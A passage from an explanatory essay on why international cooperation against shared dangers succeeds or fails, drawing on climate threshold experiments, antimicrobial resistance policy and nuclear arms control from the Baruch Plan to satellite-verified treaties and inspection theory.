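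Ninety percent of groups raised at least $120 when the threshold was known, compared with 30% with no warning, 40% with the wide warning and 70% with the narrow one. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, though the narrow warning significantly increased contributions.

Only 20% of the groups with the narrow warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this needed only $2 more per player than the usual $20. Ordinary free riding is enough to explain the shortfall, since Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts that self-interested players would stop at about $125, and these groups averaged $124. The researchers instead see it as a failure to take precautions.

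A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. A 2026 paper by Hurlstone, White and Newell, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this online with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. When the players knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, every group reached it. A threshold of 150 was much harder:

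| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| The threshold was 150 | 64% |
| It was between 100 and 200 | 28% |
| It was between 50 and 150, then a warning that it was between 135 and 165 | 28% |
| It was between 50 and 150, then a warning that it was between 145 and 155 | 36% |

The top row shows that even a certain catastrophe is not enough to ensure cooperation when preventing it requires large contributions. A fair share of 150 tokens is 30, which leaves a player with 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails. Giving nothing leaves 4. If the ten rounds were a single decision, contributing would be worthwhile only if the player thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the others would contribute their shares. With a threshold of 100, a one-in-nine chance would be enough.

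The warnings made people give more, but they came too late to improve the odds of reaching 150 tokens. Groups that had been aiming for about 100 tokens had typically given around 60 by the halfway point, and the rules allowed them at most another 100, so they could succeed only if nearly everyone gave the maximum in almost every remaining round. Barrett and Dannenberg had already raised the concern that real warnings may be false, may never come, or may come too late, leaving governments few options besides adapting.

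Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty has to fall to within roughly 10% of the threshold, but they acknowledge that nobody can match the games' numbers to the real climate. No single percentage can apply everywhere, because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it.

### The two-degree goal

Governments have tried to agree on a threshold for dangerous climate change. In 1992 they agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate system but did not define it. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a limit of 2°C of warming and called it "the scientific view". A year later, in Cancún, governments were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both figures. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one well-known estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.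 The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s, so on that estimate it has been in the range where the threshold could lie for decades, and nobody knows exactly where in that range the threshold is.

Under both agreements, each country decides what to pledge. In 2012 Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out that the Copenhagen pledges would almost certainly miss the 2°C goal, and suggested that countries might not keep even those. The second prediction was less accurate. In 2020 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected the G20, the group of major economies, to do better overall than its pledges for that year, but called those pledges modest. This is consistent with the argument by Downs and colleagues that governments tend to keep promises that require little.

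The Paris pledges were more ambitious but still too weak. When governments made them, analysts expected them to limit warming to about 2.7°C. In October 2026, UNEP estimated that warming would reach 2.6°C this century if countries kept their latest pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Like the students in the laboratory, countries pledged less than their common goal required and are on course to fall short of their pledges, though by much less than the students did.

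According to UNEP's text, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), fully carrying out the new pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100, after the smallest overshoot still possible, would take a 45% cut. The text also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions. Falling costs probably explain much of this progress, since a country that builds solar plants because they are cheap benefits whether or not others do the same.

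UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, and it measures countries' progress against a path that peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and then falls. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it also shows that 1.5°C was never the kind of threshold the students faced. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. The danger therefore looks gradual to a government deciding whether to wait another five years, even if there is an abrupt threshold at some higher temperature.

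The climate record fits the theory but does not prove it, because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs and some large emitters expected to lose less from warming than others. Either factor could have kept the pledges weak even if scientists had located the threshold exactly. Setting a limit may still have helped, because people in the experiments contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

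### Could governments save themselves at the last minute?

Governments might do little until disaster is close and then do whatever is necessary. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, use a mathematical model to examine when this would happen. Each generation in the model emits carbon for its own benefit and leaves the accumulated stock to the next. If every country would collapse at the same known level of carbon, countries emit as usual until they reach it, then stop the stock from growing. At that point they need a treaty only to coordinate, if at all, because the generation at the brink would lose everything by continuing. This prevents collapse, but that generation and all later ones must live in a damaged climate and consume much less than the generations before the brink did.

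The prospect of a rescue can make things worse. In a two-country version of the model, both countries know they will share the cuts when they reach the brink, so a country that emits an extra tonne today will have to make only about half of the extra cut later. Each may therefore emit more beforehand than it would if there were no brink. A treaty is more useful at this earlier stage, when it can slow the approach to the brink.

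Fear of collapse may not be enough if countries face it at different times. A low-lying country such as the Maldives may be close to collapse while others are still far from it. In the model, the others then cut their emissions only to the extent that they want to avoid the cost of taking in refugees, which may not be enough to save the most vulnerable countries. A treaty can save some of them, but a small, poor country has little money to pay the rest of the world for larger cuts.

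A 2013 experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had similar results. When six players had equal funds and equal risks, 88% of groups avoided catastrophe. The figure was 75% when two players were rich and also faced the higher risk, but only 13% when the four poor players faced the higher risk. Rich players helped the poor when they were in as much danger themselves, and mostly did not when they were in less.

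Maggi and Staiger argue that their last-minute rescue could still happen if countries don't know exactly where the brink is. The two papers make different assumptions about the loss, which explains why this seems to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg. Maggi and Staiger treat a common collapse as infinitely bad. That makes *X* infinite, and with it the dividing line *X*/(*c* − *b*), so no amount of uncertainty stops countries from acting. The disagreement is about whether governments would treat a possible climate catastrophe as infinitely bad, and their behaviour so far suggests that they don't.

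Disbelief may be a bigger obstacle than uncertainty. Maggi and Staiger show that if enough countries deny that there is a brink, the others may be unable to keep the world from crossing it. *Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump* (Colgan and Genovese, 2025) describes how the second Trump administration turned the United States away from its predecessor's climate policies. Delay is another obstacle. An ice sheet may take centuries to collapse after the world crosses its threshold, so the people who could prevent the collapse would not suffer most of the harm, and they would have to care a good deal about their descendants to act.

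Competitors could therefore plausibly cooperate at the last minute to avert a disaster if they all face it at the same time, believe the threat is real and would suffer from it soon. Climate change does not meet these conditions well.

### Students and governments

A student who loses €15 loses little and answers to nobody, whereas a government answers to voters and companies, some of whom gain from the emissions it would have to cut. Those pressures probably make cooperation harder than it was in the laboratory. The students were also more generous than pure self-interest predicts. With an uncertain threshold, self-interested players would buy no chips, but the students bought about 77 per group. Most of those chips cost only €0.10 each, and governments can rarely be generous at so little expense.

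The length of the games matters too. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game made a single decision, whereas governments meet every year and can respond to one another. In the ten-round Australian game, groups that never learned the threshold had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with almost none in the one-decision game. Repetition seems to reduce the effect of uncertainty. But even ten rounds last only an hour or so, and the players collect their money soon afterwards.

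Culture may matter less than expected. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment of this type, in which communication helped even culturally mixed groups but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

The most serious objection for a study of competitors is that the players were not rivals. They could lose money together, but nobody gained power when another player became poorer. In the 2012 game with a known threshold, a student who bought nothing while the other nine bought their fair shares would make the group miss the threshold and lose €9.75 as a result. The others would lose €15.75 each, leaving that student €6 ahead of them. A student who valued their own payoff minus a fraction *w* of the others' average payoff would prefer this outcome once *w* passed about 0.62.

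Much weaker rivalry could have the same effect when the threshold is uncertain. A chip protects rivals as well as its buyer, so a rivalrous student values its benefits at only (1 − *w*) times the usual amount but still pays the full price. With *w* = 0.5, the dividing line drops from 15.8 chips to 7.7. Cooperation should then fail even when the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a range of 10 chips, where four of the ten groups of ordinary students made themselves completely safe.

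## Antimicrobial resistance: slow harm and private gain

The harm from antimicrobial resistance builds gradually, whereas a group in the climate games that missed the threshold lost its money at a known moment. Bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites evolve until the drugs that once killed them stop working, and this happens at different speeds for different drugs and in different places. Most of the research concerns antibiotics, which treat bacterial infections.

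A course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones, which then multiply with less competition. Some resistant bacteria can also pass their resistance genes to other species. The patient, or the farmer who gives the drug to pigs, benefits within days or weeks. Everybody else faces a very slightly higher chance that the drug will fail them, perhaps years later in another country. When someone dies because the drug failed, nobody can trace the death to one prescription or farm.

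Suppose a course of antibiotics does $30 of harm by adding to resistance, $18 of it in the patient's own country. The patient bears almost none of this harm and takes the drug if it seems worth the price. A government that cares only about its own citizens should want to prevent courses that are worth less than $18 to the patient. Only courses worth between $18 and $30 call for an international agreement, because the country gains from them while the world as a whole loses. The need for an agreement therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm falls within the country. If resistance spread evenly around the world at once, a country with 1% of the world's people would bear only $0.30 of the $30, and its government would have almost no reason of its own to limit use.

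### How many people die

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated deaths in 204 countries and territories in two ways. Deaths attributable to resistance would not have happened if drugs had worked against the same infections. Deaths associated with resistance would not have happened without the infections. The table gives the estimates in millions, with 95% ranges.

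| | Attributable | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.14 (1.00–1.28) | 4.71 (4.23–5.19) |
| 2050, forecast | 1.91 (1.56–2.26) | 8.22 (6.85–9.65) |
| 2025 to 2050 in total, forecast | 39.1 (33.0–46.0) | 169 (145–196) |

In this forecast, deaths attributable to antimicrobial resistance rise by 70% between 2022 and 2050, or less than 2% a year, mainly because the population grows and ages. The age-adjusted death rate falls from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000. Among children under five, attributable deaths fell by 60% between 1990 and 2021, probably because of vaccines and cleaner water.

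Medical progress has hidden much of the harm. Between 1990 and 2019, growing resistance among bacteria added about 675,000 associated deaths a year, while falling death rates from sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection, reduced them by more than 3 million. Official statistics also hide some of the harm because they give each death a single underlying cause, so a cancer patient who dies of an infection from a drip counts as a cancer death.

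The real uncertainty is probably wider than the ranges in the table, because Naghavi and colleagues used models to fill in places with no data. The medical charity MSF warns in its *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) that weak laboratories leave the worst-affected places under-represented. Forecasts have also changed a lot. An influential 2014 review projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, and the new figure for attributable deaths is less than a fifth of that.

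### Three problems under one name

Overuse is a joint-effort problem, because resistance grows with everybody's use. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites an August study that found persistent overuse among people in 72% of the countries and territories with data. Farms matter at least as much, since livestock account for as much as 73% of global sales of a range of antimicrobials, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN High Level Meeting Approves Milestone Commitment to Reduce Deaths*.

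Poor sanitation and surveillance are closer to a weakest-link problem. A resistant strain can spread unnoticed in a hospital without clean water or a laboratory, and travellers can then carry it to other countries. Good hygiene elsewhere slows its spread, so the outcome does not depend only on the weakest country. According to the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), 22% of the world's health facilities lack basic water services. Better sanitation, vaccination and infection control could prevent more than 750,000 deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries would gain by acting alone, but many cannot afford to, as Barrett thought was the case for India with smallpox.

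New antibiotics are a best-shot problem, since one successful drug can treat patients everywhere. But Yvan Hutin, who directed WHO's work on resistance, said in 2024 that bacteria often become resistant to a new drug within ten years. Each new drug therefore brings back the problem of overuse.

Naghavi and colleagues compared two of these approaches. Better care and better access to existing antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which are especially hard to treat, would prevent 11.1 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of better care, because the 92 million include deaths unrelated to resistance.

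### What countries did alone

Farmers have long fed healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Sweden banned these growth promoters in 1986, Denmark ended their use in stages between 1995 and 1999, and the European Union banned the last of them in 2006.

Frank Aarestrup and colleagues measured the effect in Denmark on *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can cause serious infections in hospitals. In 1995, 73% of samples from chickens resisted avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to the hospital drug vancomycin. By 2000, five years after Denmark banned avoparcin, 6% did. In pigs, resistance hardly changed until farmers also cut back on another growth promoter, tylosin, because the same bacteria tended to resist both drugs. A WHO review put the cost to pig farmers at about 1% of production costs.

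China withdrew colistin as a growth promoter for farm animals in 2017. In November 2015 Yi-Yun Liu and colleagues had reported a gene, *mcr-1*, that protects bacteria against colistin, one of the last drugs that work against some infections. The gene can move between bacterial species, and Chinese farmers had been feeding animals thousands of tonnes of colistin a year. Yang Wang and colleagues found that, after the withdrawal, the share of *E. coli* samples resistant to colistin fell from 34% to 5% in pigs and from 18% to 5% in chickens. The share of people carrying *E. coli* with the gene fell from about 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019.

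These studies compare the same country before and after a ban, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. They also measure resistance rather than deaths. Still, resistance fell sharply and quickly while other countries went on using the drugs. A country that restricts its own use evidently gets much of the benefit itself, at least on farms.

Britain has had less success with people than with animals. The government spent over £560 million on tackling resistance in four years. In *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee credits the government with reducing antibiotic use in animals, but finds very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. The committee also notes that the government's newer targets are less ambitious than the earlier ones.

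### Too much and too little

WHO Director-General Tedros pointed out that overuse drives resistance, "and yet more people die from lack of access to antibiotics" (CIDRAP, *UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance*). The governments that adopted the 2024 UN declaration agreed that lack of access to antimicrobials and diagnostic tests kills more people than resistance does.

A uniform percentage cut in antibiotic use is hard to defend when some countries use too much and others too little. Suppose country A uses 30 courses per 100 people each year and needs only 20, while country B uses 10 and needs 18. If a treaty requires each to cut its use by 20%, A gives up 6 unnecessary courses per 100 people, but B gives up 2 that its patients need. A ceiling of 24 courses per 100 people would have the same effect on A and let B increase its use, as the Montreal Protocol did for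 developing countries, but it would not supply the drugs B lacks.

Overuse and shortage also occur together within countries. Someone with a cold can buy antibiotics without a prescription in a town where a child with pneumonia gets none. The Zambian delegate told the World Health Assembly in 2026 that resistance to some common antibiotics exceeded 80% in Zambia's large hospitals, and that more than half of prescriptions were for drugs on WHO's "Watch" list, which have a higher risk of causing resistance than the first-choice drugs on its "Access" list.

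Governments therefore agreed in 2024 on a target for the mix of drugs instead of the total, aiming for Access drugs to make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use worldwide by 2030. This fits the problem better than a uniform cut, but it does not cap the use of any antibiotic. A country that uses 60 courses of Access drugs and 40 of other antibiotics can reach 70% by adding 34 Access courses, without giving up any of the 40. The extra courses might save lives in country B but would make overuse worse in country A.

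### What governments have agreed

WHO's members adopted the first Global Action Plan in 2015. The number of countries with national plans rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 by 2026, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Only 22% reported both the necessary funding and full implementation.

In the 2024 declaration, governments set a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.46 million. Naghavi and colleagues expect the world to miss this goal without further measures. Governments also set a target of $100 million in international funding to help at least 60% of countries get funded plans in place. At the time 11% had dedicated funding, so the money would have to help about 95 more countries, at roughly $1 million each. Britain alone was spending more than $100 million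 a year on its own programme.

An early draft of the UN declaration on antimicrobial resistance included a target of cutting antimicrobial use in farming and food production by at least 30% by 2030, which would have cost an organised industry money. In the final text, governments agreed only to "strive to meaningfully reduce" it. Cullinan (2024) reported in *UN Draft AMR Declaration Drops Targets for Cutting Animal Antibiotic Use* that major meat-producing countries and the veterinary drug industry had pressed for the change. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know named the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in *US pressure weakens global commitments on antimicrobial resistance*.

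In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a revised Global Action Plan that runs to 2036. It prioritizes preventing infections and is not legally binding. A dispute over technology transfer, much like the one in the pandemic talks, had delayed it for months, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. Governments agreed to refer to "international and national rules", and Britain and Germany immediately said they would interpret this to mean that transfer is voluntary.

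The independent evidence panel has taken even longer. A UN advisory group recommended one in 2019, and governments asked in 2024 for it to start in 2025. Four international organisations, including WHO, launched it on 7 December 2026 at a ministerial conference in Abuja, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). They have yet to choose its 30 experts and hope to hold the first plenary meeting in 2027. The panel may help governments decide where to spend money, but the farm target was removed for reasons other than a lack of evidence.

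Cooperation on antimicrobial resistance has reached step three of the five, voluntary pledges. The pledges have probably led some governments to do more than they would have done alone, but the best-measured successes, in Denmark and China, did not depend on a global agreement.

### Would a treaty target work?

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that resistance has no single measurable goal like the 1.5°C limit on warming. It thinks that finding one could transform the global effort. Several candidates exist, but each has a drawback:

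| Target | Can governments deliver it? | Can others check it? | Could it reduce access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | Only partly, because ageing pushes the number up | Only with models | No |
| Less use in people | Yes, through rules on prescribing | Roughly, from sales | Yes |
| A higher share of Access drugs | Yes | Roughly, from sales | Probably not |
| Less use on farms | Yes, at some cost to farmers | Roughly, from sales | Yes, for poor farmers with sick animals |
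| No growth promoters | Yes, cheaply | Only partly | No |

A ban on growth promoters looks like the best starting point because it costs little and does not deprive any patient of treatment. The World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) records that 71% of countries reported no use of growth promoters in 2022. Most countries would therefore have to change little, but governments could add stricter limits later, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

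The larger difficulty is that a farmer can put the same drug in the same feed and call it disease prevention. As the Netherlands phased out growth promoters, its farmers used more antibiotics as treatment. Total use fell sharply only after the government set targets for reducing it from 2009. So a treaty would also need limits on total farm use, the kind of target meat producers defeated in 2024.

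Trade restrictions might discourage the use of antimicrobials as growth promoters. A 2019 European Union law extends the EU's ban on them to imported meat, and the rules are due to apply from September 2026. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, but it is weaker because it affects only farmers who export to Europe and is harder to enforce. Inspectors cannot reliably tell from a piece of meat what the animal ate months earlier, so they have to rely largely on certificates from the exporting country.

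Verification is generally poor. Most information about national efforts comes from a survey in which governments assess themselves. In 2026 only 36% of countries reported having a national reference laboratory that could test selected bacteria and fungi, and just over half had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. A government without such a system could break a promise to limit antibiotic use without knowing it.

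### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

Good doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve, which is bad for the company that made it. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $1,000 per course. The company must sell 100,000 courses a year for ten years to recover its money. If doctors use only 20,000 a year, it gets back $200 million, and it can break even only by persuading them to use five times as much. Something similar happened to the American company Achaogen, which won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in 2018, earned less than $1 million from it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

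Under a subscription, a health service pays a fixed sum each year for access to the drug, regardless of how much its doctors use. At $100 million a year, the company in the example breaks even whether it sells 20,000 courses or none, so it has no reason to promote overuse. England's National Health Service began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics in 2022. The Public Accounts Committee calls the model world-leading. In 2024, UN members agreed to support incentives that separate research costs from sales volume.

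The subscription removes the conflict between profit and careful use, but only in the countries that pay. Elsewhere, the company still earns more by selling more. The subscription also doesn't end free riding, because a country that contributes nothing can buy the drug once it exists. In 2021 the legal scholar Kevin Outterson estimated that a new antibiotic would need about $3.1 billion in subscriptions worldwide over ten years. England's £100 million over the same period is about 4% of that, slightly more than Britain's share of the world economy. Britain is therefore paying roughly its fair share, but its payments alone are too small to fund a new drug.

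The United States could supply most of the funding alone. A bill first introduced in Congress in 2020 would have offered between $750 million and $3 billion per drug. If a reliable supply of new antibiotics is worth that much to Americans, they are better off paying for it even if nobody else does. They may still wait for another rich country to pay first, as with asteroid defence.

Nobody yet knows how well subscriptions lead to new drugs. Both antibiotics in the English scheme were already on the market when it began, so the scheme has shown that a health service can run such contracts, but not that they change what companies develop. Subscriptions also do nothing for patients in poorer countries unless the buyers insist on access for them. A contract could require the company to register the drug widely and sell it at an affordable price, which would cost the buyers more.

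### Which conditions fail

Doubt about the danger and rivalry between states are only minor obstacles to cooperation on antimicrobial resistance. Governments broadly accept the danger, and a country gains no power over a rival whose doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics, although meat exporters do worry about losing sales to competitors. Cooperation is still weak, so it can fail even without rivalry between states.

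Most of the other conditions are missing, particularly for overuse of antimicrobials. Almost every country has to act, and so do huge numbers of doctors, patients and farmers in each one. No known threshold would make one more contribution decisive. Countries can do little to exclude or punish a holdout, and they have offered very little money to those that cannot afford to act. Monitoring is poor even where governments are willing to cooperate.

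Acting alone often benefits a government, as the bans on growth promoters suggest, but not a farmer, a patient with a cough or a company with a new drug. Governments could therefore do much more without a treaty, by regulating farms and prescriptions and by paying for new drugs. The lack of a sudden disaster probably does the most harm by weakening their political incentive to do so. A minister who restricts antibiotics annoys farmers and patients this year, while the people who would benefit are spread over decades and won't know that the restriction saved them.

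## Nuclear and biological weapons: when the danger is also an advantage

Nuclear weapons endanger the country that builds them, but they also let it deter attacks and put pressure on others. A country that gives them up may therefore end up weaker than a rival that keeps them, which makes restraint harder even for governments that fully understand the danger. Asteroids and antibiotic resistance don't create this problem, because no country gains power over a rival by letting an asteroid hit or by using too many antibiotics.

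States that want only to be safe can also end up in an arms race, because what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The table shows the outcome for one state, depending on whether it builds a new weapon and whether its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 6 | 0 |
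| It builds, wanting only safety | 5 | 2 |
| It builds, also wanting an advantage | 8 | 2 |

A state that wants only safety does best if neither side builds weapons, but it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. This is a coordination game, and better information or more trust can solve it. A state that also wants an advantage does better by building weapons no matter what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Governments of both kinds say they are arming in self-defence, so a rival cannot easily tell them apart.

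### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch had adapted an earlier American plan, drafted by experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They did not believe inspections alone would work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

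According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch made the plan tougher. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival one.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
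| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A complete ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Penalties | International, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each side's plan required the other to take the main risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the process. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that his government wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs and then have to trust that the Soviet Union was not building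 any.

American officials had several reasons not to offer more. The army was shrinking after the war, and they thought they needed the bomb to protect Western Europe from much larger Soviet forces. They also hoped it would give them leverage in other negotiations. Most of them were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to win it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon.

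After the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin had committed fully to building a bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race either, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Foreign inspectors could have located Soviet atomic plants for American bombers, and their presence might have weakened a regime that depended on secrecy. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, as they dominated the UN.

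In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They are probably right, though the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. Better diplomacy might have avoided some mistakes, such as Baruch's long fight over the veto. The veto hardly mattered, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war without a vote. But even with better diplomacy, the United States would still have had the bomb and the Soviet Union would still have been determined to get it.

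### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two countries were close to war for nearly two weeks, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It helped both sides avoid an accidental war without reducing either side's military power, so concern about relative advantage did not prevent the agreement.

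In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could check compliance without entering each other's territory. An explosion in the air produces radioactive dust that the wind carries across borders, and an American aircraft had picked up such dust from the first Soviet test in 1949. Explosions in the open also produce flashes and pressure waves that distant instruments can detect.

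Underground tests were harder to check because the tremors from small ones resembled earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union suspected spying and would accept no more than three. They therefore left underground tests out of the treaty.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world, but it did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals and had more to lose from a ban, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

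### Missiles that satellites could count

By the late 1960s each superpower had a secure second strike, meaning it could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has this ability. Suppose a government thinks that 100 warheads reaching their targets would deter any enemy, and that 10% of its arsenal would survive a surprise attack. It needs 1,000 warheads. More would add little, so the government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a limit above that number.

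If the rival built a missile shield that could shoot down half of the surviving warheads, the government would need 2,000 instead of 1,000. The rival would then face twice as many warheads and might respond by expanding both its shield and its own arsenal. This is a clear case of the security dilemma, since even a purely defensive system makes the other side less safe. The dilemma explains why Gorbachev objected so strongly to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

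In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two small missile-defense sites each, and later to one. They also signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide sites and launchers from them.

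However, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The United States was putting three warheads on each of 550 missiles, for a total of 1,650, and the Soviet Union soon did much the same. The superpowers had limited what was easy to count, but they kept competing over the number of warheads.

John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful agreements have served several purposes at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. In his account, the ABM Treaty served all three. An official who wanted fewer weapons could therefore support it alongside one who wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building a better missile defense. Signing the treaty does not by itself show that either government had put the common danger first.

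### Why inspection can be dangerous

A country could in principle prove that it was keeping any promise by letting in enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries hardly ever do this because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where to aim missiles or how weak the army is. A country that lets inspectors see enough to confirm it is keeping its promise may therefore become easier to attack.

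Suppose country B promises not to build a weapon and country A sends inspectors. Keeping the deal is worth 10 to each country, compared with 0 for an arms race. If B secretly builds the weapon, it gets 30, unless A catches it first, in which case the deal ends and B gets 0. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth 30(1 − *d*) on average, so B keeps its promise only if *d* is at least two-thirds.

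But the same inspections give A information that it could use to attack B or to outbuild it. Let this be worth *ed* to A, where *e* measures how much the inspectors learn besides what they came for. A keeps the deal only if *ed* is no more than 10. In general, if the deal is worth *V* to each side and successful cheating is worth *G*, a safe level of inspection exists only when

1 − *V*/*G* ≤ *V*/*e*.

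The left side is the lowest chance of detection that deters B, and the right side is the highest that B can safely allow. The table gives three examples with *V* = 10.

| Gain from cheating, *G* | What inspectors learn, *e* | Lowest *d* that deters B | Highest *d* that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 50% | No |
| 15 | 20 | 33% | 50% | Yes |

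In the bottom row, B has less to gain by cheating, so looser inspections are enough. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, which needs less checking than a limit of zero because one hidden bomb matters much less to a rival that has a hundred of its own.

If A can reach the required *d* from outside, with satellites or spies, B does not have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think this is why a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964 and a similar one succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. They find the same pattern between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and the great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how badly its forces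 had deteriorated.

Iraq is their most striking example. It had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory, but he also lived in them while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

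Relative advantage seems to play little part in this theory. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a country that expects to win an arms race should prefer to agree on the result and save the money. If a race would leave A with 600 missiles and B with 300, they could settle for 200 and 100. But this works only if both sides expect roughly the same outcome. Suppose both expect A to finish with 600 missiles, but A expects B to have 100 and B expects to have 500. A will demand six missiles for each of B's, and B will refuse anything much worse than equality. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in this way in 1946, when Groves expected a long American monopoly and Stalin expected to catch up. Inspections would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about the future.

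### Inspectors with limited access

The superpowers eventually let inspectors in. In the early 1980s they were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which were moved by truck and hard to track by satellite. The Reagan administration proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to secret American factories.

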